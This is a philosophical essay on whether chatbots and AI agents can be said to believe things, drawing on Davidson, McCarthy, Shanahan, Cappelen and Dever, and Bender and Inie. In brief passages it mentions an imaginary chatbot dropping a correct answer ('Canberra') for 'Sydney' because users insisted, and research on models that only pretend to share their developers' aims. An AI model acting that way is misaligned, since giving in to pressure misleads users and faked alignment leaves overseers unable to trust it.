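Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, looks for evidence in experiments. In one by Karen Wynn and her colleagues, infants as young as five months saw a toy go behind a screen and a second toy join it. When the screen dropped, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Infants that age are more than a year away from having much language. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations.

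Roskies argues that the phrase "concept of belief" changes meaning during Davidson's argument. If it means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, many psychologists think children acquire it at around four. Yet two-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and nobody doubts that they believe what they say. If the phrase means only understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be, the infants at the screen already seem to have the concept without language. Davidson could answer that a long look is not surprise in his sense. But he would then have to show that belief requires the more demanding kind of surprise, which his example was supposed to establish.

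These replies make it hard to hold that belief requires speech, but they do not show that speech is enough. Davidson meant by language the ability to express one's own thoughts and understand other people's, so a parrot that says "the cat is in the oak" would not qualify. A chatbot is in some ways the reverse of Malcolm's dog, since it can produce fluent sentences about the cat but has no body with which to chase it. Someone who accepts that the dog has a belief because of what it does may reasonably ask what the chatbot does besides talk.

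Animal studies also show how much results depend on the choice of test. Dogs fail the mirror test, in which an animal has to notice a mark on its own forehead, but they pass a similar test based on the smell of their own urine. Tests may instead favor chatbots, because most of the tests given to them consist of sentences. Even a suitable test may produce results that fit two explanations. Several studies found that chimpanzees consider what a competitor can see when deciding whether to go for food. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call thought the simplest explanation was that chimpanzees understand what others can see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk thought it simpler to say that chimpanzees reason only about bodies and lines of gaze.

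### What "the company believes" commits a speaker to

A newspaper can report that a company believes a lawsuit has no merit without sounding odd, even though companies have no brains of their own. One explanation is that the sentence summarises the beliefs of the company's members, just as "the average family has 1.8 children" summarises facts about many families. On this view, a group believes something if all or most of its members do.

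The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who developed her account in *On Social Facts* (1989), rejected this explanation. In one of her arguments, the same five people make up a college's library committee and its food committee, and each privately believes that the library owns a million books. The library committee has discussed the figure and adopted it, while the food committee has never raised the subject. It is natural to say that the library committee believes the library has a million books, but strange to say this of the food committee. Since the people and their private beliefs are the same in both cases, a summary of those beliefs cannot explain the difference.

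According to Gilbert, the members of the library committee have jointly committed themselves to believing the figure as a body. If a member disputes it at the next meeting without first making clear that she is speaking only for herself, the others have a reason to complain. On this account, a committee can believe something that none of its members believes privately, for example after a compromise.

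Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that accounts of this kind count some lies as sincere statements of belief. The directors of a tobacco company might all know that smoking causes cancer but agree to adopt the position that it is safe. If joint acceptance is enough for belief, the company believes that smoking is safe and is sincere when it advertises this. Lackey thinks the company is plainly lying. In her view, a group believes something only if a significant share of the members with decision-making power believe it, and their reasons for believing it do not seriously conflict when combined. A defender of Gilbert can reply that the directors committed themselves to saying that smoking is safe, which is different from committing themselves to believing it. The defender then needs a way to tell these commitments apart, and one obvious way is to consider what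 the directors privately believe.

Saying that a company believes something is therefore a weaker precedent for machines than it first appears. It shows that people apply "believes" to things that are neither alive nor conscious in their own right. But both Gilbert and Lackey explain a company's belief through people who have minds, and a journalist who doubts the company's statement can ask the directors what they think. No one plays that role for a chatbot. Its developers may never have considered a user's question, and may disagree with the chatbot's answer.

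### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", listed dogs, corporations and thermostats together as things whose beliefs we can talk about. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that saying a machine believes something is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair it.

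McCarthy argues that talk of beliefs is useful even to an engineer who has a complete listing of a program, because she usually can't see what state the program is in at a given moment, and simulating it might be a billion times too slow. She may also find a fault faster by first asking which false belief would produce it. In McCarthy's own house, for example, the upstairs rooms had become too hot. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat "believed" that the water was too cold. In fact a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water but "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. Each suspicion directed attention to a different part of the system.

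McCarthy writes B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. His simplest thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree above. It can have three beliefs:

- "The room is too cold", in the state that turns the heat on.
- "The room is too hot", in the state that turns it off.
- "The room is OK", in the states between.

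The thermostat has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. The three sentences are in our language and need not exist inside the thermostat. It doesn't have to understand the concept of being too cold. Armstrong's answer to Davidson is similar, since in both cases the speaker chooses the words, and they don't describe how the believer thinks.

McCarthy does not accept just any assignment of beliefs. He judges the whole set together. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, include obvious consequences of one another, and change for good reasons and not too quickly. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals. If it makes assertions, they should be among its beliefs, unless we credit it with a goal that involves lying. He also prefers economy. Suppose that one assignment, B₁, contains only beliefs that another, B₂, also contains, but not the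 other way round:

∀s ∀p (B₁(s, p) → B₂(s, p))

If two descriptions of a machine's beliefs account for everything it does equally well, we should choose the one with fewer beliefs. Under this rule, a stone has no beliefs, because a belief would not help explain anything it does.

Searle found the claim about thermostats absurd. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named the three above. Searle made his serious objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), where he argued that the study of the mind begins from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is mistaken. He understood belief as a conscious state that the brain causes, and he accepted that dogs have beliefs, partly because their sense organs resemble ours. Other critics object that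 thermostats would also have beliefs under Dennett's intentional stance. They take this to show that something doesn't have beliefs just because attributing beliefs to it yields useful predictions.

McCarthy accepts the conclusion that they consider absurd, but he calls the benefit of ascribing beliefs to a thermostat modest and admits that he chose the example partly to provoke. His condition for legitimacy, that the ascription express the same information about a machine as about a person, is harder to meet than he suggests. If a caretaker believes that a room is too cold, we also expect her to put on a jumper, warn a visitor or check for an open window, whereas we expect a thermostat only to turn on the furnace. The sentence expresses the same information in both cases only if the listener already knows that the subject is a thermostat and expects nothing else.

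A chatbot comes closer to meeting these wider expectations, because it can answer questions about jumpers and windows too. McCarthy also thought that mental terms are most useful for things whose structure we understand very incompletely, which is true of large language models. His other requirements are harder for them to meet. One is that beliefs should change for good reasons, but the imaginary chatbot sometimes gave up its answer of Canberra merely because users insisted.

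### What Turing predicted and what Wittgenstein observed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He did not think common usage could determine whether machines think, however. The paper opens by rejecting as absurd the idea of settling that question with an opinion poll, and instead proposes testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation.

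The first half of the prediction has largely come true, since people now say that ChatGPT thinks something and expect to be understood. But they can still expect to be contradicted, even by people who use the same program and agree about what it does. A listener may let the remark pass in conversation but object to it in an article about what machines are.

Wittgenstein, writing at around the same time as Turing, observes in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks, though we also say it of dolls and ghosts. In a similar remark about seeing, hearing and being conscious, he means likeness in behaviour. Both sides of the debate over language models can appeal to these remarks, because a chatbot resembles a person in conversation more closely than any dog does, but it has no face, doesn't get tired, and may be holding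 thousands of other conversations at the same time. Wittgenstein does not say how much likeness is enough. His discussion of dolls also suggests that not every use of a word should count equally, because he treats a child's talk of a doll in pain as secondary to talk of people in pain, which the child must learn first.

### Counting verbs and asking users

In a 2025 study in *Technical Communication Quarterly*, Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker and Jordan Smith examined how often journalists describe AI with mental verbs. They searched the News on the Web corpus, which contains more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries, for verbs such as "learns", "means" and "knows" used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". These pairings were less common than the researchers had expected, according to SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026). The most frequent verb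 with "AI" was "needs", with 661 instances, and the most frequent with "ChatGPT" was "knows", with 32.

Many of the 661 examples have nothing to do with minds. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like "the soup needs salt". In "AI needs to be trained", the verb expresses an obligation on the people who do the training. The researchers thought that some sentences, such as "AI needs to understand the real world", came closer to describing AI as a person, and concluded that anthropomorphism is a matter of degree. News From The States reports a similar finding for "learns", which in context did not always imply that the technology was like a person.

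The counts are hard to interpret on their own. The figure for "needs" amounts to about one instance in 30 million words, but most of those words are about politics, sport and other subjects. Measuring how readily journalists say that ChatGPT knows something would require comparing the 32 instances with all the sentences in which they could have said it. Journalists may also write more cautiously than they speak. The researchers mention Associated Press guidance against linking human emotions to AI models as a possible influence.

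A different method produced much higher figures. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined a year of research abstracts from the Association for Computational Linguistics and news articles from the same period. They found anthropomorphic descriptions in 74% of the abstracts and 88% of the articles. Both studies can be right because they counted different things. Shardlow and colleagues counted any article with at least one anthropomorphic description of any kind, such as a statement that a model "understands" a question, while the corpus study counted particular verbs next to two particular names.

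Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 adults in the United States how far ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. About two thirds answered above the lowest point on the scale, and people who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings. Someone who answered just above the minimum may only have been unwilling to rule experience out. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median answer for 2024 was 5% among members of the American public and 1% among AI researchers. The two surveys are compatible, because a person who thinks there is a 5% chance could well answer above the minimum on Colombatto and Fleming's scale.

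Neither result measures how many people think that chatbots have beliefs. Colombatto and Fleming found that people's ratings of mental capacities fell along two dimensions, experience and intelligence, so someone can say that ChatGPT knows a great deal but feels nothing. Researchers would have to ask people about belief itself, ideally using a particular case, such as whether ChatGPT still thinks, after the user has closed the conversation, that a certain scientist wrote a paper.

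The way people talk about AI may also affect how they answer surveys. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) examine this influence in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*, and note that critics say anthropomorphic language sets misleading expectations and inflates claims. If some respondents say ChatGPT knows things because they read it in headlines, their answers are not independent evidence that the headlines are right.

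### When a common way of speaking is evidence

Usage is the main evidence for what an ordinary word means, so the fact that people say dogs believe things counts against a definition of belief that covers only humans. But usage cannot show that Malcolm's dog really believes anything, because people who understand a word can still apply it to the wrong things. For many centuries, writers on bees called the largest bee in a hive its king, and they were wrong about the bee even though they knew what a king was. Malcolm paid close attention to ordinary language but held that doing so is not sufficient to resolve philosophical problems, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)*.

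A speaker's response to learning more about a thing can help show whether she was mistaken, speaking metaphorically or using a word in a wider sense. Someone who called the queen bee a king would withdraw the word after seeing her lay eggs. Suppose a user says ChatGPT knows she is allergic to nuts, because she mentioned it last week, and then learns that her version keeps nothing from earlier conversations. If she takes the remark back, it was a factual claim about the program, and it was false. A user who says ChatGPT knows the capital of Australia may keep her remark after an engineer explains next-token prediction, just as a biologist's account of the dog's brain would not stop Malcolm's neighbours from saying what the dog thinks.

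The Blog of the APA's *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024) describes Kareem, who regards ChatGPT as a sophisticated program and might accept an expert's word that it works without awareness. Like the rest of us, he would still find it very difficult to avoid words such as "know" and "think", which help people write prompts and anticipate what the program will do. He can say that he doesn't mean these words as he would of a person. The post then raises the question of what he does mean, which can't be settled by pointing to his habit of using them.

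## Murray Shanahan's case for caution, and the reply of Cappelen and Dever

Shanahan would say that people like Kareem are using a convenient shorthand, which is harmless until somebody reads too much into it. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the view that ChatGPT literally knows and believes things, so on their view Kareem is right. The two sides agree about most of what chatbots do but disagree about how much of the ordinary meaning of "believes" applies to them.

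### Burundi and the bare model

Shanahan wrote "Talking About Large Language Models" in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published it in a journal in 2024. He doesn't mind someone saying that her watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Such remarks are harmless because nobody takes them seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time. It is harder to treat similar remarks about language models as mere figures of speech, because telling a model to "think step by step", for example, can improve its answers to reasoning problems.

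In Shanahan's main example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then gets the same answer from BOT, an imaginary program built on a language model. She might say that both Bob and BOT knew the answer. But Bob understands that Alice asked the question and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask someone who knows the region or argue the point with her.

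BOT's bare model only computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" are likely to be followed by "Burundi" is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that she knows that twinkle twinkle little. The model handles both cases in the same way, but it matters to the people asking that one answer depends on a real border and the other only on the words of a rhyme.

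Shanahan considers the objection that a network might develop something worth calling knowledge because it helps with prediction. He replies that a bare model's internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth, since the model has no access to anything outside its text. This is the weakest step in his argument, because Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves, yet it kept a record of the board and used it. Shanahan could still say that keeping a record of something is different from being able to check it, and he cares most about checking.

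Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole program has beliefs, but he still answers no for one as simple as BOT.

### The pot of water

Shanahan explains this answer with an example in his 2024 note. Someone points across the room and asks whether a pot is full of water. Maya says it is, then walks over, looks inside and finds it empty. She comes back, says she was wrong and takes the pot to the tap. What she saw changed both what she says and what she does. Shanahan regards situations like this as the original setting for the word "belief". The word helps us understand what Maya is doing. She believed the pot was full, and now she is filling it because she believes it's empty.

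A simple chatbot can give sensible answers about pots. If a user types that she filled her pot five minutes ago, it can reply that the pot is probably still full. But if the pot has a crack, the chatbot can't check the pot itself and relies on the user to notice water on the floor and type another message.

Shanahan ranks systems by how close they come to this scene. He puts the bare model at the bottom because he ties belief to behaviour and the model is completely passive. He accepts that it encodes knowledge, but points out that an encyclopedia does too. A chatbot is one step up, since it at least has behaviour that talk of beliefs might explain.

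The next step is a system that also takes images. The user can send a photograph of her pot, so the answer depends partly on the pot instead of only on her description. But she still decides what to photograph, and the system may respond to the wrong part of the picture. Shanahan gives the example of a system that says there is a dog in a picture because the picture contains a kennel. Similarly, a system might say the pot is full because the stove is lit.

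Systems with tools come above this because they can look for evidence themselves. If the pot had a sensor, such a system could read the water level, and the reading might contradict its previous answer. Robots and characters in simulated worlds come at the top because they can move around and act on what they find. A robot could cross the kitchen, look into the pot and fill it. Shanahan remains cautious even about robots. In one early system, a language model suggested steps such as finding a sponge, and a separate part used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. The language model had learned its words from text alone, and the robot used them only to take instructions and describe its actions.

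Speakers need less caution at each step because they have fewer corrections to add. People who hear that Maya believes the pot is full will expect her to check it if asked, and to change her mind if it's empty. Someone who says the same of a chatbot should add that it can't check, but that warning would be unnecessary for a robot that can.

### A claim about appropriate use

Some readers took the original article to mean that chatbots merely predict text and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan rejects this reading in the note. When he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means roughly that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be if a person said the same thing. He dislikes claims about what things "really" are and prefers to ask how people use words, or should use them. He also regrets writing that many intelligent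 tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as".

In the note, Shanahan clarifies his position more than he retreats from it. He had already explained, in a footnote to the original article, that asking whether something "really" has a property means asking whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about that thing. He had also allowed that some system built on a language model might deserve to be called a believer.

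The word "appropriate" is ambiguous, however. Saying that a chatbot believes something might be inappropriate because it misleads listeners, or because "believes" does not fit something so unlike a person. Shanahan gives both reasons. If everyone understood exactly what chatbots can and cannot do, the first reason would no longer apply, but chatbots would be just as unlike people as before.

### Starting from ordinary observations

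Cappelen and Dever defend what they call the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. On this view it makes assertions, believes and desires things, and carries out plans. They leave consciousness aside. Their argument begins with an observation that they think anyone can make, which is that ChatGPT understands questions and answers them. They add that mental features are connected, so that evidence for one is also evidence for others. Two of these connections lead from answers to beliefs:

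- Anything that can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right has knowledge of that subject.
- Anything that knows something also believes it.

If ChatGPT reliably answers questions about France, then it knows that Paris is the capital, and therefore believes it. Similarly, if it answers questions, then it acts, and if it acts, then it has intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever think most philosophers work in the wrong order when they start with a theory of belief and then ask whether chatbots satisfy it, as with the seven definitions applied to the Canberra chatbot. Biologists could identify frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. Similarly, we can find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin by asking Mandarin speakers to talk to her, even though linguists still disagree about the form grammatical rules take. Cappelen and Dever treat answering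 questions as strong evidence of having a mind, though this evidence could turn out to be misleading. They do not claim that answering questions is all there is to having a mind.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that people are excellent at detecting minds, and would put the success rate well above 99%. People seldom mistake a refrigerator for a thinker, and even ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, did not fool people for long. But people saw through ELIZA because it conversed badly, and a system that converses well lacks that flaw whether or not it has a mind. People developed their skill among humans, animals and household objects, where only humans could hold a conversation, so their past success is little evidence of how well they judge the first machines that can.

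Cappelen and Dever deny that people are speaking loosely about chatbots. Someone who says her refrigerator is angry with her will take it back if a friend asks whether refrigerators get angry. But if she says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London and the friend questions whether it did, she will stand by her claim and describe the route. She can also say that Simon answered her question and so did Claude, which would be odd if "answered" were literal for Simon and loose for Claude.

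These examples support "told" and "answered" better than "believes". Cappelen and Dever supply the conversations themselves, and someone who insists that ChatGPT told her the route might hesitate to say that it believes the train is faster than the bus. Cappelen and Dever need the connections to get from answers to beliefs. A pocket calculator gives correct results for a huge variety of sums, but few people would say it believes that 17 × 23 = 391. They could reply that a calculator doesn't answer questions, because it doesn't understand them. But then a sceptic who denies that ChatGPT understands anything will also deny that it answers questions in this sense.

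Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, draw a more modest conclusion from a similar starting point. They think the everyday practice of attributing beliefs to chatbots gives us some reason to do so, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They apply this to states such as belief and knowledge, understood in an undemanding way, and are more cautious about consciousness. They also warn against treating every failure as evidence of a missing mental capacity. Models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. The mistake may be more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Shanahan could accept much of this as a description of useful everyday talk, though he would add more warnings about how unlike people these systems are.

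### The game of lacks

Critics often object that chatbots lack something that belief requires, such as a body or a concept of truth. Cappelen and Dever call the resulting dispute the game of lacks. If L is the missing feature, the critic argues:

If ChatGPT has beliefs, it has L.
ChatGPT does not have L.
Therefore, ChatGPT does not have beliefs.

One possible reply is that belief doesn't require L. The best evidence for this would be a person who lacks L but plainly has beliefs. Another reply is that ChatGPT does have L, perhaps in an unfamiliar form. Cappelen and Dever sometimes defend this reply by turning the critic's argument around:

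If ChatGPT has beliefs, it has L.
ChatGPT has beliefs.
Therefore, ChatGPT has L.

Both arguments are valid, so the choice between them depends on which second premise has better support. Suppose a detective has a signed confession from Smith that he shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If the objector's only reason is that most people in the area don't own one, the detective should conclude that Smith does. If instead the detective has only a weak motive to go on, and a thorough search of Smith's house and the gun shop's records finds no sign of a gun, she should consider that he may be innocent.

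With chatbots, the two sides often disagree about which premise has better support. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Cappelen and Dever can accept that meaning requires these intentions and conclude that ChatGPT has them, since it told us that Paris is the capital of France. This won't persuade someone who is surer that programs lack intentions than that ChatGPT told us anything. She will conclude instead that ChatGPT told us nothing.

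### A body, and a bag of marbles

Cappelen and Dever admit that reversing the argument is less effective when the disputed feature is belief, because they infer beliefs from answers instead of observing beliefs directly. They rely mainly on other replies to Shanahan.

Cappelen and Dever begin with Shanahan's claim that a simple chatbot does not inhabit the world that people share. In one sense it does, since the computers running it are in that world. They recognise that Shanahan means more than this, but doubt that he can require a typical human life for belief. Many people cannot walk or speak aloud, and people at different times and places have lived in very different ways, yet all of them have beliefs.

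Shanahan's more specific requirement is that a believer must be able to update its beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from the world. Cappelen and Dever point out that many people are dogmatic or biased and don't do this, yet they still have beliefs. They also argue that ChatGPT can do it. They told it that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that someone had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to 0%, as probability theory requires:

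P(red | small) = P(small | red) × P(red) / P(small) = 0 × 0.999 / 0.001 = 0

It then called blue only "very likely", which was too cautious.

A critic may say that ChatGPT merely received more text. Cappelen and Dever reply that being told about marbles is a way of learning about them, because text connects ChatGPT to the world much as eyes and ears connect people to it. They also deny that a believer needs several kinds of evidence to check against one another, since someone who doubts what one person tells her can ask another.

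### The strongest answer open to Shanahan

Shanahan has a good answer to the point about dogmatic people. He requires a general ability to update beliefs and says explicitly that the requirement does not concern any specific belief. A man who ignores all evidence about vaccines will still notice that a pot is empty. A real counterexample would be a person who has beliefs but cannot learn anything from the world.

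He can also say that the marble test measures something else. The messages contained everything ChatGPT needed, and its answer would have been the same if there had been no bag. Maya can discover that the pot is empty even if everyone in the kitchen has told her it's full. A chatbot without tools may catch a false claim about Paris because its training text contained a lot about Paris, but it can't discover that a user is mistaken about the pot on her own stove. It also can't ask anyone else, so the advice to check one person's word against another's doesn't help it.

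But Shanahan's strongest answer is that he isn't playing the game of lacks, which is about whether some feature is necessary for belief. After his clarification, he claims only that we need more caveats as we move further from the word's original use. The example of a paralysed woman who depends on others to tell her what is in the kitchen doesn't refute this claim, because she has so much else in common with other people that nobody needs a caveat before hearing what she believes.

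Cappelen and Dever add caveats of their own. They tentatively suggest that ChatGPT believes things because it is disposed to say them, whereas we usually suppose that people say things because they believe them. They also allow that these dispositions may be evidence for ChatGPT only in an extended sense of "evidence". Someone told that ChatGPT believes Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia would not guess any of this. The suggestion about belief also makes it hard to distinguish changing one's mind from giving in. When users pressed the imaginary chatbot until it answered "Sydney", it would seem to have believed that Sydney is the capital as soon as it was disposed to say so.

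Cappelen and Dever could answer that if the question is how people use words, actual usage supports their view. Users know that ChatGPT has no body, and they still say without caveats that it understands them. Shanahan allows that such systems may change how we use words like "believes", but he worries about what listeners will expect in the meantime. Someone who hears that ChatGPT thinks a shop is open may assume that it has looked up the opening hours. Researchers could test how often people make such assumptions, and the results would bear on his advice more directly than another argument about whether ChatGPT literally has beliefs.

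### Agents that check results

Many agents in 2026 can retrieve pages, run code and check the results. Suppose one is repairing a program that puts the wrong dates on invoices. It writes that the fault is in the rule for leap years, changes the rule and runs a test, which fails for 31 December. It then writes that the fault must be elsewhere, opens another file and finds that the program changes the year a day late. This is close to the scene with the pot, because the agent did something to find out, and the result changed what it said and did next.

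On Shanahan's ranking, this agent is above a chatbot and below a robot, so we are more justified than we would be with a chatbot in saying that it thought the fault was in the leap-year rule until it ran the test. Saying so explains why the agent opened the second file, and we no longer have to add that it can't check. Responding to feedback is not enough on its own, since McCarthy's thermostat responds to the temperature, but the agent can also report what the test showed and use the result to decide where to look next.

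A single ranking is too simple for such agents, however, because their ability to check a claim depends on what the claim is about. Running a program to check a claim about it is equivalent to walking over to the pot. For a claim about an actual pot, the same agent may be no better off than a chatbot. Retrieving a page falls between these cases. If a restaurant's website lists the wrong hours, an agent that reads it will be wrong too, although it can look for a second source. Shanahan's reasoning therefore gives stronger support for saying that the agent believes the test failed than for saying that it believes the restaurant is open.

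Shanahan's ranking draws no line between systems that have beliefs in the full sense and systems that do not. It also leaves open what happens inside the agent. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) is relevant to this second question, because it reports that models form and update beliefs that guide their choice of action. The researchers count changes in a model's internal representations as belief formation, and study them within a single context. A model can meet this definition without finding out anything about the world outside its text, so the result does not show that it could pass Shanahan's test with the pot.

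An agent's words and actions might also disagree. When Maya finds the pot empty, she says so and fills it. If an agent said the leap-year rule was fine but kept editing it, we would not know whether to judge its belief by the report or the edits. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies agents' beliefs using probes, the agents' reports and changes to their internal activity.

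The ranking also leaves out how long a belief lasts. If the agent keeps no notes between sessions, a programmer may say on Tuesday that it knows where the fault is and then have to explain the fault to it on Wednesday.

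## Bender and Inie's substitutes for mental words, and the dispute over the Hugging Face agents

Shanahan lets people keep the word "believes" if they add the right warnings. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen would rather replace it. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they deny that AI systems make mistakes, make up facts or answer questions, because they think these phrases describe software as if it were a person. This contradicts Cappelen and Dever, whose argument starts from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions.

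### From "answer" to "output"

In June 2026 they followed their January article with a guide, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. Writers should learn to notice anthropomorphic words, find alternatives and get into the habit of using them. The alternatives describe what people build or use a system to do, and they present people, not software, as the ones who act. These are some of the substitutions:

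| Usual wording | Substitute |
|---|---|
| artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| chatbots are good at … | chatbots are good for … |
| hallucination | undesirable output |
| goal | success condition |
| answer | output |
| chatbot | conversation simulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

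Bender and Inie offer no substitutes for emotional words, since they think computers have no emotions to describe. They warn that such words are easy to miss, as in saying that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task or that one had to "coax" a reply out of it. They admit that some of their phrases are clunky and invite better suggestions for "AI agent".

Some of the substitutes are improvements. "Automatic transcription" makes it clear that the customer will get a written text. "Good for" makes a writer think about who is using the chatbot and for what. But "undesirable output" is less informative than "hallucination". A shop's chatbot produces undesirable output if it invents a refund policy, swears at a customer or replies in the wrong language, and only the invented policy is a hallucination. Bender and Inie point out that the system produces all its text in the same way and that it is people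 who find some of it undesirable. But the shop still needs to know which problem it has, and "false statement" would identify this one without using a mental term.

"Success condition" can't always replace "goal" either. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a building where the post room is at the end of the corridor, and count a trip as a success if the robot reaches the post room. In another building, the robot drives past the post room and stops at the end of the corridor. The success condition was reaching the post room, but the robot was heading for the end of the corridor. "Goal" can describe what a system works towards as well as what its makers wanted, and here the two differ.

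Their advice also applies to belief. The sentence "The agent repairing the invoice program thought the fault was in the leap-year rule" could become "The agent's output named the leap-year rule as the fault, and its next command changed that rule." The new sentence is accurate, but readers must infer that the agent would probably have looked elsewhere if it had found evidence against that diagnosis.

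### A program named UNDERSTAND

The names a programmer gives to the parts of a program do not affect how it runs. In a passage that Bender and Inie quote, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues in 1976 about names such as UNDERSTAND, which he called wishful mnemonics. He wrote that a researcher who gives this name to the main loop of his program has assumed what he ought to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

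Suppose the loop looks for the word "where" in a question and then searches a list of places. Calling it UNDERSTAND makes a wrong reply look like a misunderstanding, whereas a colleague who sees the name G0034 has to ask what the loop does and soon learns that it only matches words.

McDermott objects to researchers taking a cognitive word for granted, but his test lets them justify the word if G0034 passes. If changing an internal state of the imaginary Canberra chatbot changed its travel plans accordingly, researchers would have some support for calling that state a belief. Bender and Inie take his warning further and want to keep cognitive words for people. But not all of their own terms meet his standard. Unlike the neutral "G0034", "conversation simulator" implies that no real conversation takes place, which also needs an argument.

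Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, look for a similar kind of self-deception in current research. To measure how common the wording is, they take sentences about a "model", "system" or "network" and have a small language model estimate whether a human or a non-human pronoun would fit better in its place:

A = log [P(he or she) / P(it)]

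A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if A is above zero, and an abstract counts if it contains at least one such sentence. Among 158,847 computer science abstracts, the share that counted rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among abstracts that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. These figures are lower than the 74% that Shardlow and colleagues found in computational linguistics abstracts, but the two teams used different definitions and samples. A high score doesn't show what the researchers believed about their model, since it depends only on which pronoun fits the sentence.

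Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about five assumptions that may lie behind the words:

- Human-like methods are the best way to train models.
- A model has to reason about human values to be safe and helpful.
- Researchers should measure models in the ways they measure people.
- Human-like behaviour calls for human-like judgements of blame or intention.
- Using a model is like talking to a person.

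For each assumption, they describe research that doesn't rely on it. Telling models to reason step by step in words improved their results, but other researchers have had a model pass its internal activity directly to the next step without putting it into words. Exams written for people can miss weaknesses that people don't share, such as a model's difficulty with tasks that are rare in its training text.

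The assumption about intentions matters most for belief. Researchers studying whether a model only pretends to share its developers' aims might take expressions of discomfort in its text as evidence of its inner state. But developers often train models to write like a character with values and feelings, so these expressions may reflect the style the developers chose rather than an inner state.

Unlike Bender and Inie, Ibrahim and Cheng don't want to give up comparisons to humans. They list step-by-step reasoning among the successes of thinking about models in human terms. Their examples show that other methods can also work, but not that human-like words kept researchers from trying those methods sooner. That would be hard to establish without knowing what the same researchers would have done if they had used different words.

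### False, misleading or evasive

Bender and Inie give several reasons for avoiding mental terms, and these need different kinds of evidence. One reason is that the words are false. They hold that "asked" and "told" imply an ability to understand communication and a desire to take part in it, which they think software lacks. Confirming this takes an account of what asking and telling require and evidence about the system, which a survey of readers can't provide. Philosophers disagree about both the account and the evidence.

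Another reason to replace mental words is that they mislead users. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same facts in different words, then compare what they expect from the system or, better, how they use it. The result wouldn't show whether the words are true, since a true sentence can still mislead.

Bender and Inie also argue that mental words hide who is responsible. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, readers may not think about the company that released it. To test this, researchers have to compare how much readers blame the company after reading a report with mental words and one without them. Both versions have to mention the company equally often, or researchers can't tell whether a mental word or a missing name changed how much readers blamed it.

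In a set of slides, Bender (2026) also quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who complained in 1985 that people who talk about machines as if they were human also start to talk about humans as if they were machines. His example was writing on computer-assisted learning that reduced education to the training of reflexes. Evidence for Dijkstra's claim would have to come from how people describe pupils and colleagues, not from how they describe chatbots.

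### Experiments on trust and blame

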